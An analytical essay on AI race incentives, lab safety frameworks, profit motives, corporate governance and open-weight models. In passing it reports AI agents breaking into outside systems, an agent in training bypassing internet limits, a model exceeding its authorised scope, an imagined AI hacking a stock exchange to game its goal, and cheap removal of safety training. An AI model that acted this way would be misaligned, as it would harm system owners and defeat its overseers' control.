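*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result than Armstrong and colleagues. When the winner of a race gains a large advantage and a catastrophe would hit everyone, the players in its model deploy early as though the risk did not exist, however large the catastrophe. For example, suppose a company is sure that its rival will deploy a system with a 10% chance of ruining both of them. If deploying first would leave the chance at 10%, the company faces the same expected loss either way, so only the prize for being first affects its decision. This result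 differs from the usual theory of investment, in which a sensible firm waits when mistakes are costly and irreversible.

The weak point of that reasoning is the assumption that going first adds nothing to the risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the second team can overtake the leader only with a less safe system, so its winning makes a disaster more likely, and the size of the loss matters again. Waiting may also make a system safer. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) includes a formula for this trade-off, in which the value of a prize depends on a discount rate and on a hazard rate that changes with the time of deployment. Suppose the discount rate is 5% a year, and one more month of work would reduce the hazard from 2% to 1.9% a year. Waiting is then worthwhile if the developer loses less than about 1.4% of its prize by doing so. With a discount rate of 20%, that limit falls to about 0.5%, so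 an impatient developer has much less reason to wait.

Some recent work argues that governments could avoid a race to AGI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that a state, usually the United States, should try to reach AGI first. People who hold that view typically assume that another actor is already racing or soon will be. This assumption can become true because each side may take the other's preparations as evidence of a race and respond with its own. A government that decides to stop can also order the companies on its territory to stop, while a company can only stop itself, so these arguments support regulation more than they support expecting a company to show restraint on its own.

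### When companies might cooperate

Askell and colleagues used a simpler game to work out what would make restraint rational. Two companies each choose to develop carefully or to cut corners. From one company's point of view there are four outcomes: both are careful (worth *a*), it alone is careful (*b*), it alone cuts corners (*c*), or both cut corners (*d*). If it thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, it should be careful when

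*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Suppose each company gets 10 if both are careful (*a*) and 4 if both cut corners (*d*). If only one cuts corners, it gets 12 (*c*) and the careful one gets 2 (*b*). Each company then gets 2 more by cutting corners, whatever its rival does, so both cut corners and get 4 instead of 10. The five conditions that Askell and colleagues list are ways of changing these numbers.

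If unsafe products bring lawsuits or lose customers, *c* might drop from 12 to 9. Being careful is then the better choice as long as the company thinks its rival is more than 67% likely to do the same. If being the only careful company also becomes less harmful, so that *b* rises from 2 to 3, the required confidence falls to 50%. If mutual carelessness also becomes less attractive, so that *d* falls from 4 to 3, any confidence at all is enough. The other two conditions are a higher *a*, the reward for mutual care, and a higher *p*, the company's trust in its rival.

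Trust also explains why the models disagree about catastrophe. A company that expects its rival to be careful has a strong reason to avoid causing a disaster, because none would happen otherwise. A company that is certain its rival will be reckless may expect a disaster whatever it does, as in the bleak 2025 result. The size of the danger may therefore do little to restrain companies unless they trust each other.

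Real companies choose repeatedly, which should discourage them from cutting corners, because a company that does so today can expect retaliation later. Askell and colleagues thought that one-shot games, in which each company chooses only once, were more likely to make people too pessimistic than too optimistic, except when progress is so fast that companies could have something close to a single choice. They also objected to treating companies as pure profit-seekers, though they did so in their own analysis. Companies are run by people, many of whom care about the results of their work. If everyone assumes otherwise, companies may trust each other less and act on that distrust.

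In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project with good values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. The promise was meant to make a race less intense. In their later safety frameworks, both OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the opposite case, in which a rival is not careful enough.

### OpenAI's allowance for careless rivals

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, covers three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. It requires adequate safeguards before release if a model reaches the "High" level in any of these, and during development as well if it reaches "Critical".

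The "Marginal risk" section of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes the company's safeguard requirements depend partly on competitors. If another frontier developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

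OpenAI justifies the clause by saying that a careless release elsewhere makes the world more dangerous and limits what its own safeguards can achieve. This is fairly convincing for misuse, because someone who can already get help with a weapon from an unguarded model gains little if OpenAI's model helps too. It is much less convincing for a model that causes harm on its own initiative. If a rival's system has a 1% chance of doing something terrible, adding a second system with an independent 1% chance almost doubles the total risk. Yet the clause covers all three kinds of capability, including AI self-improvement, where loss of human control is one of OpenAI's stated concerns.

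Fortune (2025) reported that critics attacked the clause, among other parts of the new framework. The obvious fear is that companies will lower their standards in turn, each citing the last one's lower standard. OpenAI's conditions guard against the simplest form of this. Two companies with the same clause could not drag each other down, because each would have to keep a higher standard than the other. But a third company with no such rule could set a low standard, and both could then move to just above it. The least careful company with a sufficiently capable model would strongly influence everyone's minimum standard.

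The public announcement is a useful safeguard, but OpenAI also takes rivals into account in a way that doesn't require one. When the company's Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. A careless competitor could therefore make a release look more acceptable without OpenAI invoking the clause.

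The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the new version of the framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Faster testing fits the competition argument, but a company might also test faster because it has automated the work, and OpenAI did present automated tests as a way to keep up with more frequent releases.

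In 2026, however, the Hugging Face incident, a serious accident of its own, seems to have influenced OpenAI more than the fear of falling behind, at least for a time. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger safeguards, citing the incident and early evidence that the coming model Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI also paused some training without waiting for its competitors to do the same. It was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

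### Anthropic's conditional promise to pause

Anthropic had made a stronger promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had been committed since 2023 to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

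The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company writes of the industry-wide standards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It attributes the change to a "collective action problem", a term Askell and colleagues also used. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

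An appendix on competitors contains what is left of the promise to pause. It covers three situations:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
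- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and will delay until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

None of these policies commits a company to delay when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a close race is the most dangerous, because the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. Anthropic's policy in effect matches the model's equilibrium, since it commits the company to caution when it is far ahead and makes no fixed commitment when it isn't. Even when a company is far ahead, a delay uses up the lead that justifies it, so a company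 with a six-month lead can wait roughly six months before the commitment lapses, or less if its competitors speed up.

The appendix also applies only to very powerful systems. Anthropic's working test for its "highly capable" category is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

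Anthropic's supporters can point out that the old promise was less binding than it seemed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who had pushed for the change, explains that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. The post also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause even if others did not. Readers reassured by the old wording were therefore relying on a promise that Anthropic had reserved the right to withdraw, and it did so when keeping the promise would have put it at a competitive disadvantage. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

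Anthropic's argument that pausing could make the world less safe may be correct. It depends on Anthropic being more careful than the companies that would overtake it, and on its presence at the frontier making some difference to how they behave. The race model can't show whether either condition holds, because its teams differ only in capability. But any developer could make the same argument. If each believes it is the responsible one, all will carry on, and an outsider can't tell from the argument alone which is right.

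Some of Anthropic's commitments do not depend on what rivals do. It promises to keep its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, to publish risk reports every three to six months and to send some of them to outside reviewers. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, although every company has that freedom. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the July edition, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

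## The profit motive

Even a developer with no rivals could have a financial reason to neglect safety. It would keep the money it saved by cutting a test short, while most of the harm from a faulty system would fall on people who own none of its shares. The race model leaves out the money a real monopolist has to spend on precautions. In that model, precautions only slow a team down, so a team with no rivals always takes them in full.

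Racing doesn't require profit either. The Manhattan Project had no shareholders, but its scientists feared that Germany would build the bomb first. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and earlier that year Sam Altman had written to Elon Musk that if people were going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Removing the investors from such a project would not change the race. Anyone arguing against for-profit developers in particular therefore has to identify some harm that seeking profit causes by itself.

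### A ceiling on losses

A company can lose no more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion builds a system that does $10 trillion of harm to other people, the shareholders lose their $1 trillion and the victims bear the remaining $9 trillion, so the company faces a tenth of the loss it causes.

Suppose the chance of this disaster is 1%, and more testing would halve it. That would be worth $50 billion to society (0.5% of $10 trillion) but only $5 billion to the shareholders. If the testing costs $20 billion, it is well worth doing for society, but a company run strictly for its owners won't do it.

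Legal scholars call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article of that name by the economist Steven Shavell. He showed that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause tend to take too little care. They also have less reason to buy insurance, since much of the loss it would cover would otherwise fall on strangers. Judson Boomhower found evidence of the problem in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, a 2019 study of Texas oil and gas producers. After a rule made it harder for producers to escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy, environmental damage fell and many small producers left the business, while most large ones carried on much as before.

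The $1 trillion in the example is close to the market value of a real frontier developer. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put Anthropic's market value at around $1.3 trillion shortly after its listing. The owners could lose that much, but victims could collect far less, because most of the value is expected future profit that might vanish after a disaster. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives the company's cash and short-term investments on 30 September as $131.8 billion. Anthropic had also committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, so victims might have to compete with its suppliers for whatever remained.

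The remedy that worked in Texas would be hard to apply here. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares, that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a solution in a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Courts would add punitive damages when a system causes a small harm that could easily have been far larger, so the company would pay for the risk of a catastrophe in instalments, before one happened.

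The added damages would be large and hard to set, because nobody knows the ratio of small accidents to disasters for a disaster that has never happened. Suppose a certain kind of carelessness leads to 1,000 small accidents for every $10 trillion disaster, and the company could never pay $9 trillion of that. A court would have to add $9 billion to the damages for each small accident to cover the shortfall. If the ratio were 100 to 1, it would have to add $90 billion.

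The ceiling on losses is an awkward argument against profit because it depends on what a builder owns, whatever its reasons for building. A startup worth $1 billion with the same dangerous system would face one ten-thousandth of the loss, and volunteers with no assets would face none. Profits raise the ceiling, so on this argument alone a rich company should be more careful than a poor one. The profit motive does its damage through the gains, because the owners collect all of them if a gamble succeeds.

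Weighing profits against legal damages also makes no sense if everybody dies. No court would award damages, but the shareholders, managers and programmers would die too, so they presumably have a reason to prevent it.

### Self-preservation and office life

LessWrong users argued over this kind of self-interest in 2011. One of them, a sceptic about the Singularity Institute, expected that some research team would be able to build an AI to maximise its employer's share price long before anyone had a Friendly one. The sceptic wrote that nobody would stop the team, and that executives who held the AI back might even be breaking their legal duty to shareholders.

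Several people replied that switching on an AI told to maximise IBM's share price would be suicide. It would be unlikely to invent brilliant products. It might instead hack the stock exchange, make the price depend on a number in its own memory, and turn the universe into hardware for storing the largest possible number. To make it raise the price only in ways IBM's chief executive would approve of, its developers would first have to solve most of the problem of friendliness. A selfish researcher who understood this would therefore want the same safeguards as an altruistic one, and the Institute could hope to persuade both.

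The sceptic doubted that people inside a company would understand the danger. The sceptic argued that companies often sacrifice their own long-term interests for short-term profit, and that their structure may make unselfish researchers act selfishly. The sceptic had once worked for a medical software company. An epidemiological study had found that deploying the company's software raised child mortality, but the programmers scoffed at the idea that their work could do harm and even joked about "killing babies". According to the sceptic, most people who are told to do something dangerous will do it and find a justification, and whistleblowers become famous because they are rare.

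This is an anonymous anecdote that nobody in the discussion checked. It also concerns a danger to strangers, whereas the argument from suicide is about a danger to the programmers themselves. But it exposes a gap in that argument. Fear of death deters people only from things they believe are deadly, and a person whose salary and shares depend on a project has a reason to doubt that it is deadly. Even if nobody in the office chooses profit over safety, staff whose managers reward them for fixing whatever annoys customers will become good at noticing that kind of fault, and may not examine faults that no customer has complained about.

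Anthropic's prospectus is an unusually clear example of viewing a catastrophe in commercial terms. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complained that the company wrote little there about the risks to anyone but investors. But securities law requires a prospectus to disclose risks to investors, so the emphasis is poor evidence of what Anthropic's staff think about at work.

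The business plan in the filing is more telling. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the core of the plan as using AI to build better AI, and reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also acknowledged in the filing that models built this way could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too fast for it to evaluate them. The revenue depends on an activity that is also one of the main hazards. If commercial goals affect what people notice, they should have the strongest effect on what people notice about this activity.

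Participants in the 2011 discussion also considered what would happen if the technical problem were solved. One thought an AI devoted to the wishes of IBM's chief executive would still greatly improve humanity's prospects, because there would be more than enough wealth for everyone. The sceptic thought it might be hell for anyone whose interests the machine ignored. Karnofsky had raised the same danger that year, worrying about a greedy owner with an obedient machine. Better alignment research might even increase this danger by making the machine obey its owner more reliably.

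### Forces that favour care

Companies that sell AI have several commercial reasons to be careful, starting with their reputations. Concern for reputation protects the public less than it might, because a developer shares its reputation with the rest of the industry. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic told investors a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. That gives Anthropic a reason to want its rivals to be careful. It also means that a careless company would bear only part of the commercial damage from its own disaster, because careful companies would bear some of it too.

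Liability works well when a company can pay for the harm it causes. A company worth $1 trillion can easily pay for a break-in that costs its victims $50 million, so it has a reason to prevent one. The advocacy organisations suing Anthropic and other developers want courts to extend liability further. Moran describes their lawsuit as a claim about models *capable* of catastrophic harm. The claim is only an allegation so far, but if such claims succeed, a developer could have to pay before any catastrophe happens.

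Employees can put pressure on a company by threatening to leave. thezvi counts about 5,300 employees at Anthropic, each supporting more than $6.6 million of revenue a year, so a walkout by even a few hundred would be expensive. OpenAI's staff demonstrated this power in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within four days (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Most of the directors who had removed him then left.

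An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal, so this was not simply a victory for profit over safety. But the episode shows that staff can defeat the people whose job is to restrain the company. Whether their power favours caution depends on what they want, and employees who own shares have a financial interest in the next release. At Anthropic, ordinary employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, but many of them will have to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest.

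Profit also pays for safety work. In 2010, the Singularity Institute was worried about AGI but had only a handful of researchers, while in 2026 Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects all at once. On the day of the listing, Amodei argued that the company's stronger financial position would strengthen its resolve to "do the right thing", and he promised not to bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But Anthropic also needs the new money for computing and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion of those commitments falls due within twelve months. With bills that large, it can afford a good deal of safety research but would find it hard to stop selling for a year.

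### What ownership can enforce

OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted unusual legal structures meant to keep investors from having final control. Both are public benefit corporations in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance profit against the public good. To sue, they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. People the company puts at risk have no such right, although an advocacy group with a few million dollars could buy enough shares to sue once the company is listed. A court would still have to decide what counts as a fair balance.

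The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit behind OpenAI, has stronger powers than that, at least on paper. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation in which the foundation holds a 26% stake. A memorandum with California's attorney general gives the foundation the right to appoint and remove every director of the company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds.

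The committee's independence is less clear. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it was hard for people in that position "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has kept the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, off the commercial board for this reason. Ordinarily, though, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. To stop a release, the committee has to overrule that decision, and the events of 2023 may make its members hesitate to do so.

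Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. The trust elects four of the seven directors through a special class of stock described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the listing. But Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust chooses only three of the four freely. The fourth, whose vote could break a tie, needs the consent of a nominating committee that the founders will probably control.

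The founders hold a majority of general votes, which lets them decide who fills the other three seats. thezvi concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. The trust also has only indirect power over the chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees would have to replace directors and rely on the new board to dismiss him. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

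While the founders remain, the arrangement mostly protects the public from outside investors and depends on the founders for any other protection. In his Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), Michael Hiltzik objected that public shareholders would have "zero voice" in how the company is run. For anyone worried about profit, this may be an advantage, since no fund manager can vote out a board that delays a product. The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the motive of greed, although they may still want the shares to rise so they can give more. If fewer than three founders remain in their voting company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share disappears and the trust's majority on the board will matter more.

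Safe Superintelligence chose a simpler defence against commercial pressure. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, founded it with two colleagues in 2024, and they announced that they would sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence. The company therefore avoids the pressure to release something every few months. It is still a for-profit project whose investors expect a return, and that return can come from only one product, at the point where a mistake would do the most harm. If money runs low before then, the founders will have to persuade investors that they are close or abandon the plan, which no law obliges them to follow. Having no customers also means the company can't learn from everyday misuse and complaints, as other developers do.

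### When safety cost money in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed work that could have earned them money, in several cases after accidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for models it was preparing to release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios. OpenAI wrote in its September post *Path to Astra* that it had kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. After Anthropic discovered that its own models had broken into outside systems, it halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

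OpenAI paused work on its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after an agent in training bypassed the limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India quoted the company as saying it was pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for these models.

Customers could keep using the products already on sale, so the pauses mainly delayed later improvements. The Business Times put OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40 billion in mid-August, and Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion at the end of September. Even if the second figure is too high, the pauses do not seem to have done much immediate damage to sales. Another break-in could also have brought lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers, so a company that cared only about money might well have paused too. The pauses are good evidence that profit-seeking developers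 will stop when a visible harm has just occurred and everyone knows whose system caused it, but weaker evidence that they will stop for a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

A company gives up revenue more directly when it withholds a product. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations. It gave only a small group of testers the model's full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Security firms would presumably have paid for those abilities. But if OpenAI had released them without restrictions, anyone whose systems a customer attacked could have sued it, so here too caution was in the company's own interest.

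OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI acted on these results before the public could have seen the fault. However, the company had just had a summer of incidents, and businesses are unlikely to want an agent that exceeds its instructions. The loss may also have been temporary, since thezvi was already expecting a version 6.2 when the prospectus appeared.

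Anthropic's November decision is harder to explain as damage control. On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The delay of at least six weeks would give Anthropic time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) reports that Amodei said no specific incident prompted the delay. Rojas also reports that some of the employees who moved to safety work came from teams that make models more capable.

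Scripps News adds that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei described the resulting delays as "costly". The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones. This wait is short, but it may be useful evidence of the company's motives because it slows the process on which the business plan depends. By contrast, even a company with no interest in the public good would want better security for its weights, since this also protects Anthropic's most valuable property from theft.

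Anthropic has not published the cost of the delay, but its accounts allow a rough upper estimate. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second. If that growth continued and the delay pushed all of it back by six weeks, revenue at any later date would be about 16% lower than without the delay, or about $2.8 billion lower for a quarter the size of the third. The true figure is probably smaller, because Anthropic can still find customers for its existing models and doesn't expect growth to continue at its recent pace. A company that had $131.8 billion before the listing, and raised about $79 billion more from it, can absorb such a loss, but it is more than a token sum for one that had just made an operating loss of $567 million in a quarter.

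The six-week delay also went beyond what thezvi had expected from the prospectus, which was that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. But it was short compared with what Amodei thinks would help. In September he argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. At the third quarter's rate of growth, a full year's delay would leave Anthropic with about a fifth of the revenue it would otherwise have had, and its payments for computing would still be due.

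## Open projects

Every pause and delay of 2026 depended on the developer still controlling its model. A developer that publishes its weights gives up that control, because other people can keep running their copies whatever the developer, a court or a regulator later decides. Advocates of open AGI accept this loss because they think an AGI that many people can inspect and improve is more likely to turn out Friendly. Whether they are right depends partly on what a project opens.

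### What a project can open

Goertzel's OpenCog project publishes its code, so anyone can read how the system is meant to reason, copy it and build a different version. Readers can learn a lot from the code because OpenCog's programmers wrote much of the design by hand. They can learn much less from the code of a modern language model, since most of what the model does comes from training, and anyone with only the code would have to pay to train the model again.

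DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, as Meta did with Llama, so users get a finished model without paying to make one. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that such releases may or may not include the training data and documentation. It reserves the term "open source" for models that meet the ten criteria for open-source software, and Meta's Llama 2 did not meet them.

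Open research means publishing ideas and results. AIXI, a project led by Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University, centres on a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. Hutter has published the theory, so critics can look for mistakes in it. A criminal couldn't use it, because running it exactly would take unlimited computing power.

Open governance concerns who makes the decisions. The volunteers behind Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, elect a leader every year and can overrule that leader by a vote. EleutherAI, an AI research group, was open in a looser way when it began in 2020. Its volunteers met on a public chat server where anyone could follow the discussion and join in. DeepSeek's users can alter their own copies of a model but have no say in what the company trains next.

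A developer can also publish a model's weights while keeping its training data and test results private. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and Meta scored low in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers grade how much companies disclose about their main models. The missing test results matter most for safety. If a developer's staff saw a model deceive them and released it anyway, users would have to rediscover the fault. They might never find a fault that appears only after a particular phrase, because nobody can reliably spot such a trigger by examining the weights.

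An open-weight developer can also keep its best model private. Alibaba releases the weights of several Qwen models but not those of its frontier model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices.

### Why openness might help

Goertzel and Pitt, his colleague at Novamente, argued for open AGI at more length in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). The paper suggests nine ways to make a Friendly AGI more likely without a proof that it will be Friendly. Several, such as keeping people closely involved while an AGI first improves itself, need many participants. Goertzel and Pitt called their preference for openness intuitive and acknowledged qualitative arguments against it.

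One of their reasons was that outsiders catch mistakes. They cited a saying from open-source programming, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and added that a closed project stops outside theorists from finding flaws in its design. This is persuasive for code up to a point, though Heartbleed, a serious security flaw in the widely used OpenSSL software, was in public code for two years before anyone reported it in 2014. Weights are harder to review than code because they have no comments or readable steps. Reviewers have to test how the model behaves, which they can do better with the weights than without them. But a fix does not reach the copies people have already downloaded.

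Goertzel and Pitt also distrusted self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, even if the members are "genuine saints". Somebody might corrupt the group's leaders or seize its work by force, or a member might defect for money or power. These risks are good reasons not to rely on a single group's virtue, but weaker reasons to give everybody an AGI, since a group could instead let outsiders inspect its work without publishing anything dangerous.

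In *Transparent AGI*, a blog post written after critics attacked a petition for transparent AI, Goertzel (2016) expected open development to produce a more robust and beneficial AGI because its contributors would be diverse and would not share a commercial goal. He thought that even a harmless business plan leads the people working on it to overlook certain risks and promising ideas.

That describes OpenCog better than it describes companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral. Some commenters thought big companies would buy any successful open project. Goertzel replied that they couldn't buy everyone, citing the people behind OpenCog, who were too "crazy / idealistic", and the people behind OpenAI, who were already rich. OpenAI now keeps its frontier weights private despite its founders' wealth, perhaps because frontier models turned out to cost far more than the founders wanted to spend.

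Goertzel also argues that keeping an AGI secret may not work. If the first powerful AGI combines many different components and takes years of gradual improvement, its design will leak, because staff change jobs, big companies are poor at keeping secrets for long, and government laboratories are targets for spies. A complex system would also gain more from a large community, since academics and hobbyists could perfect the parts that no company finds profitable.

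He conceded that this depends on what an AGI turns out to be like. If a fairly small and simple design would give anyone who "knows the trick" a dramatic advantage, there is a reasonable argument for keeping the trick secret, provided one trusts the people who know it.

Today's systems fit both descriptions. The general method of training language models is public, and progress comes from many improvements and a great deal of computing, much as Goertzel expected. But a model's weights are rather like a trick, because they fit on a few hard drives and whoever copies them gets all of the model's ability without having to understand how it was trained. Goertzel's concession therefore applies more strongly to weights than to research papers.

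Even so, Goertzel was right to object that the argument "bad guys can take it" covers only one of the ways an AGI can go wrong. He wanted people to compare the risk from malicious users with the risk of mistakes, both by well-meaning groups and by groups with narrow commercial or military aims. Suppose a closed project has a 2% chance of causing disaster through malicious users and a 10% chance through its own mistakes. If opening the project raised the risk from malicious users to 8%, openness would be safer only if it also cut the risk from mistakes to below 4%. Goertzel strongly suspected that openness would reduce mistakes, but he did not estimate by how much. He suggested that a decision tree with probabilities might make the comparison clearer, but he did not draw one.

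### Why openness might hurt

The most direct objection is that nobody can close or effectively contain a model once its weights are public, as CSET points out. The Future of Life Institute recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Anthropic could switch the model off because it ran on servers the company controlled. If thousands of people had downloaded the model, nobody could have carried out the order.

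Defenders of openness can reply that stolen weights can't be recalled either, and that most models are too weak to need recalling. Permanent access also protects users if a developer withdraws a model they depend on. These are good answers for today's weaker models, but they become less reassuring as models improve. Before publishing a model, a developer has to be confident that nobody will find a catastrophic use for it as long as copies exist. Anthropic took about seven months to notice a break-in by one of its own models, which suggests how much a developer can miss even when it holds the records.

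Users of open weights can also remove the safeguards. A company that hosts its own model usually trains it to refuse dangerous requests and filters its inputs and outputs. Someone running a downloaded copy can leave out the filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues reported that they had undone the safety training of a Llama 2 model for less than $200 without damaging its general abilities. The Future of Life Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in the published models of DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral, Meta or Alibaba.

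The best reply is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data. The resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, but they could still use the missing knowledge if someone supplied it in a prompt. Filtering also works less well for skills with many harmless uses, because a model that had learned nothing useful to a hacker would probably be a poor programmer.

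Another worry is that the least careful user of an open system could cause a catastrophe, however responsible the others are. Suppose 50,000 groups can each run a dangerous open system, and each has only a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with it. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 39%.

Goertzel and Pitt responded to this concern in 2012. They noted that there were many terrorist groups, but that these groups made little use of the open knowledge already available about many dangerous technologies. The reason seemed to be social, since people who join terrorist groups can rarely turn advanced published research into working machines. Goertzel and Pitt added that nobody could say how much protection this gave.

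The need to recruit skilled engineers may give much less protection against AGI than against other technologies. An AGI is by definition as capable as a skilled engineer, so a group that had one would no longer need to recruit engineers. The group would still have to pay for hardware and do any physical work that the system could not. Open systems would also help people defend themselves. This is an advantage in computer security, where an AI that finds a flaw can often help to repair it, but defence against a new disease takes longer.

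Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, described how these problems could combine. In her scenario, a very large number of people become able to build an unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. She thought this particularly likely under four conditions:

- A safe AGI is considerably harder to build than an unsafe one.
- Progress depends more on better software than on more computing power.
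- Individuals' computing power grows quickly, and existing techniques extend more easily to an unsafe AGI than to a safe one.
- Organisations are bad at keeping software secret for long.

Bergal based the idea on her observation that large organisations made most of the progress in machine learning at the time, but smaller teams soon reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. She also described a variant in which someone builds a safe AGI first, but it can't protect people from the unsafe ones that soon follow. She was unsure how seriously to take either version and asked readers for their views.

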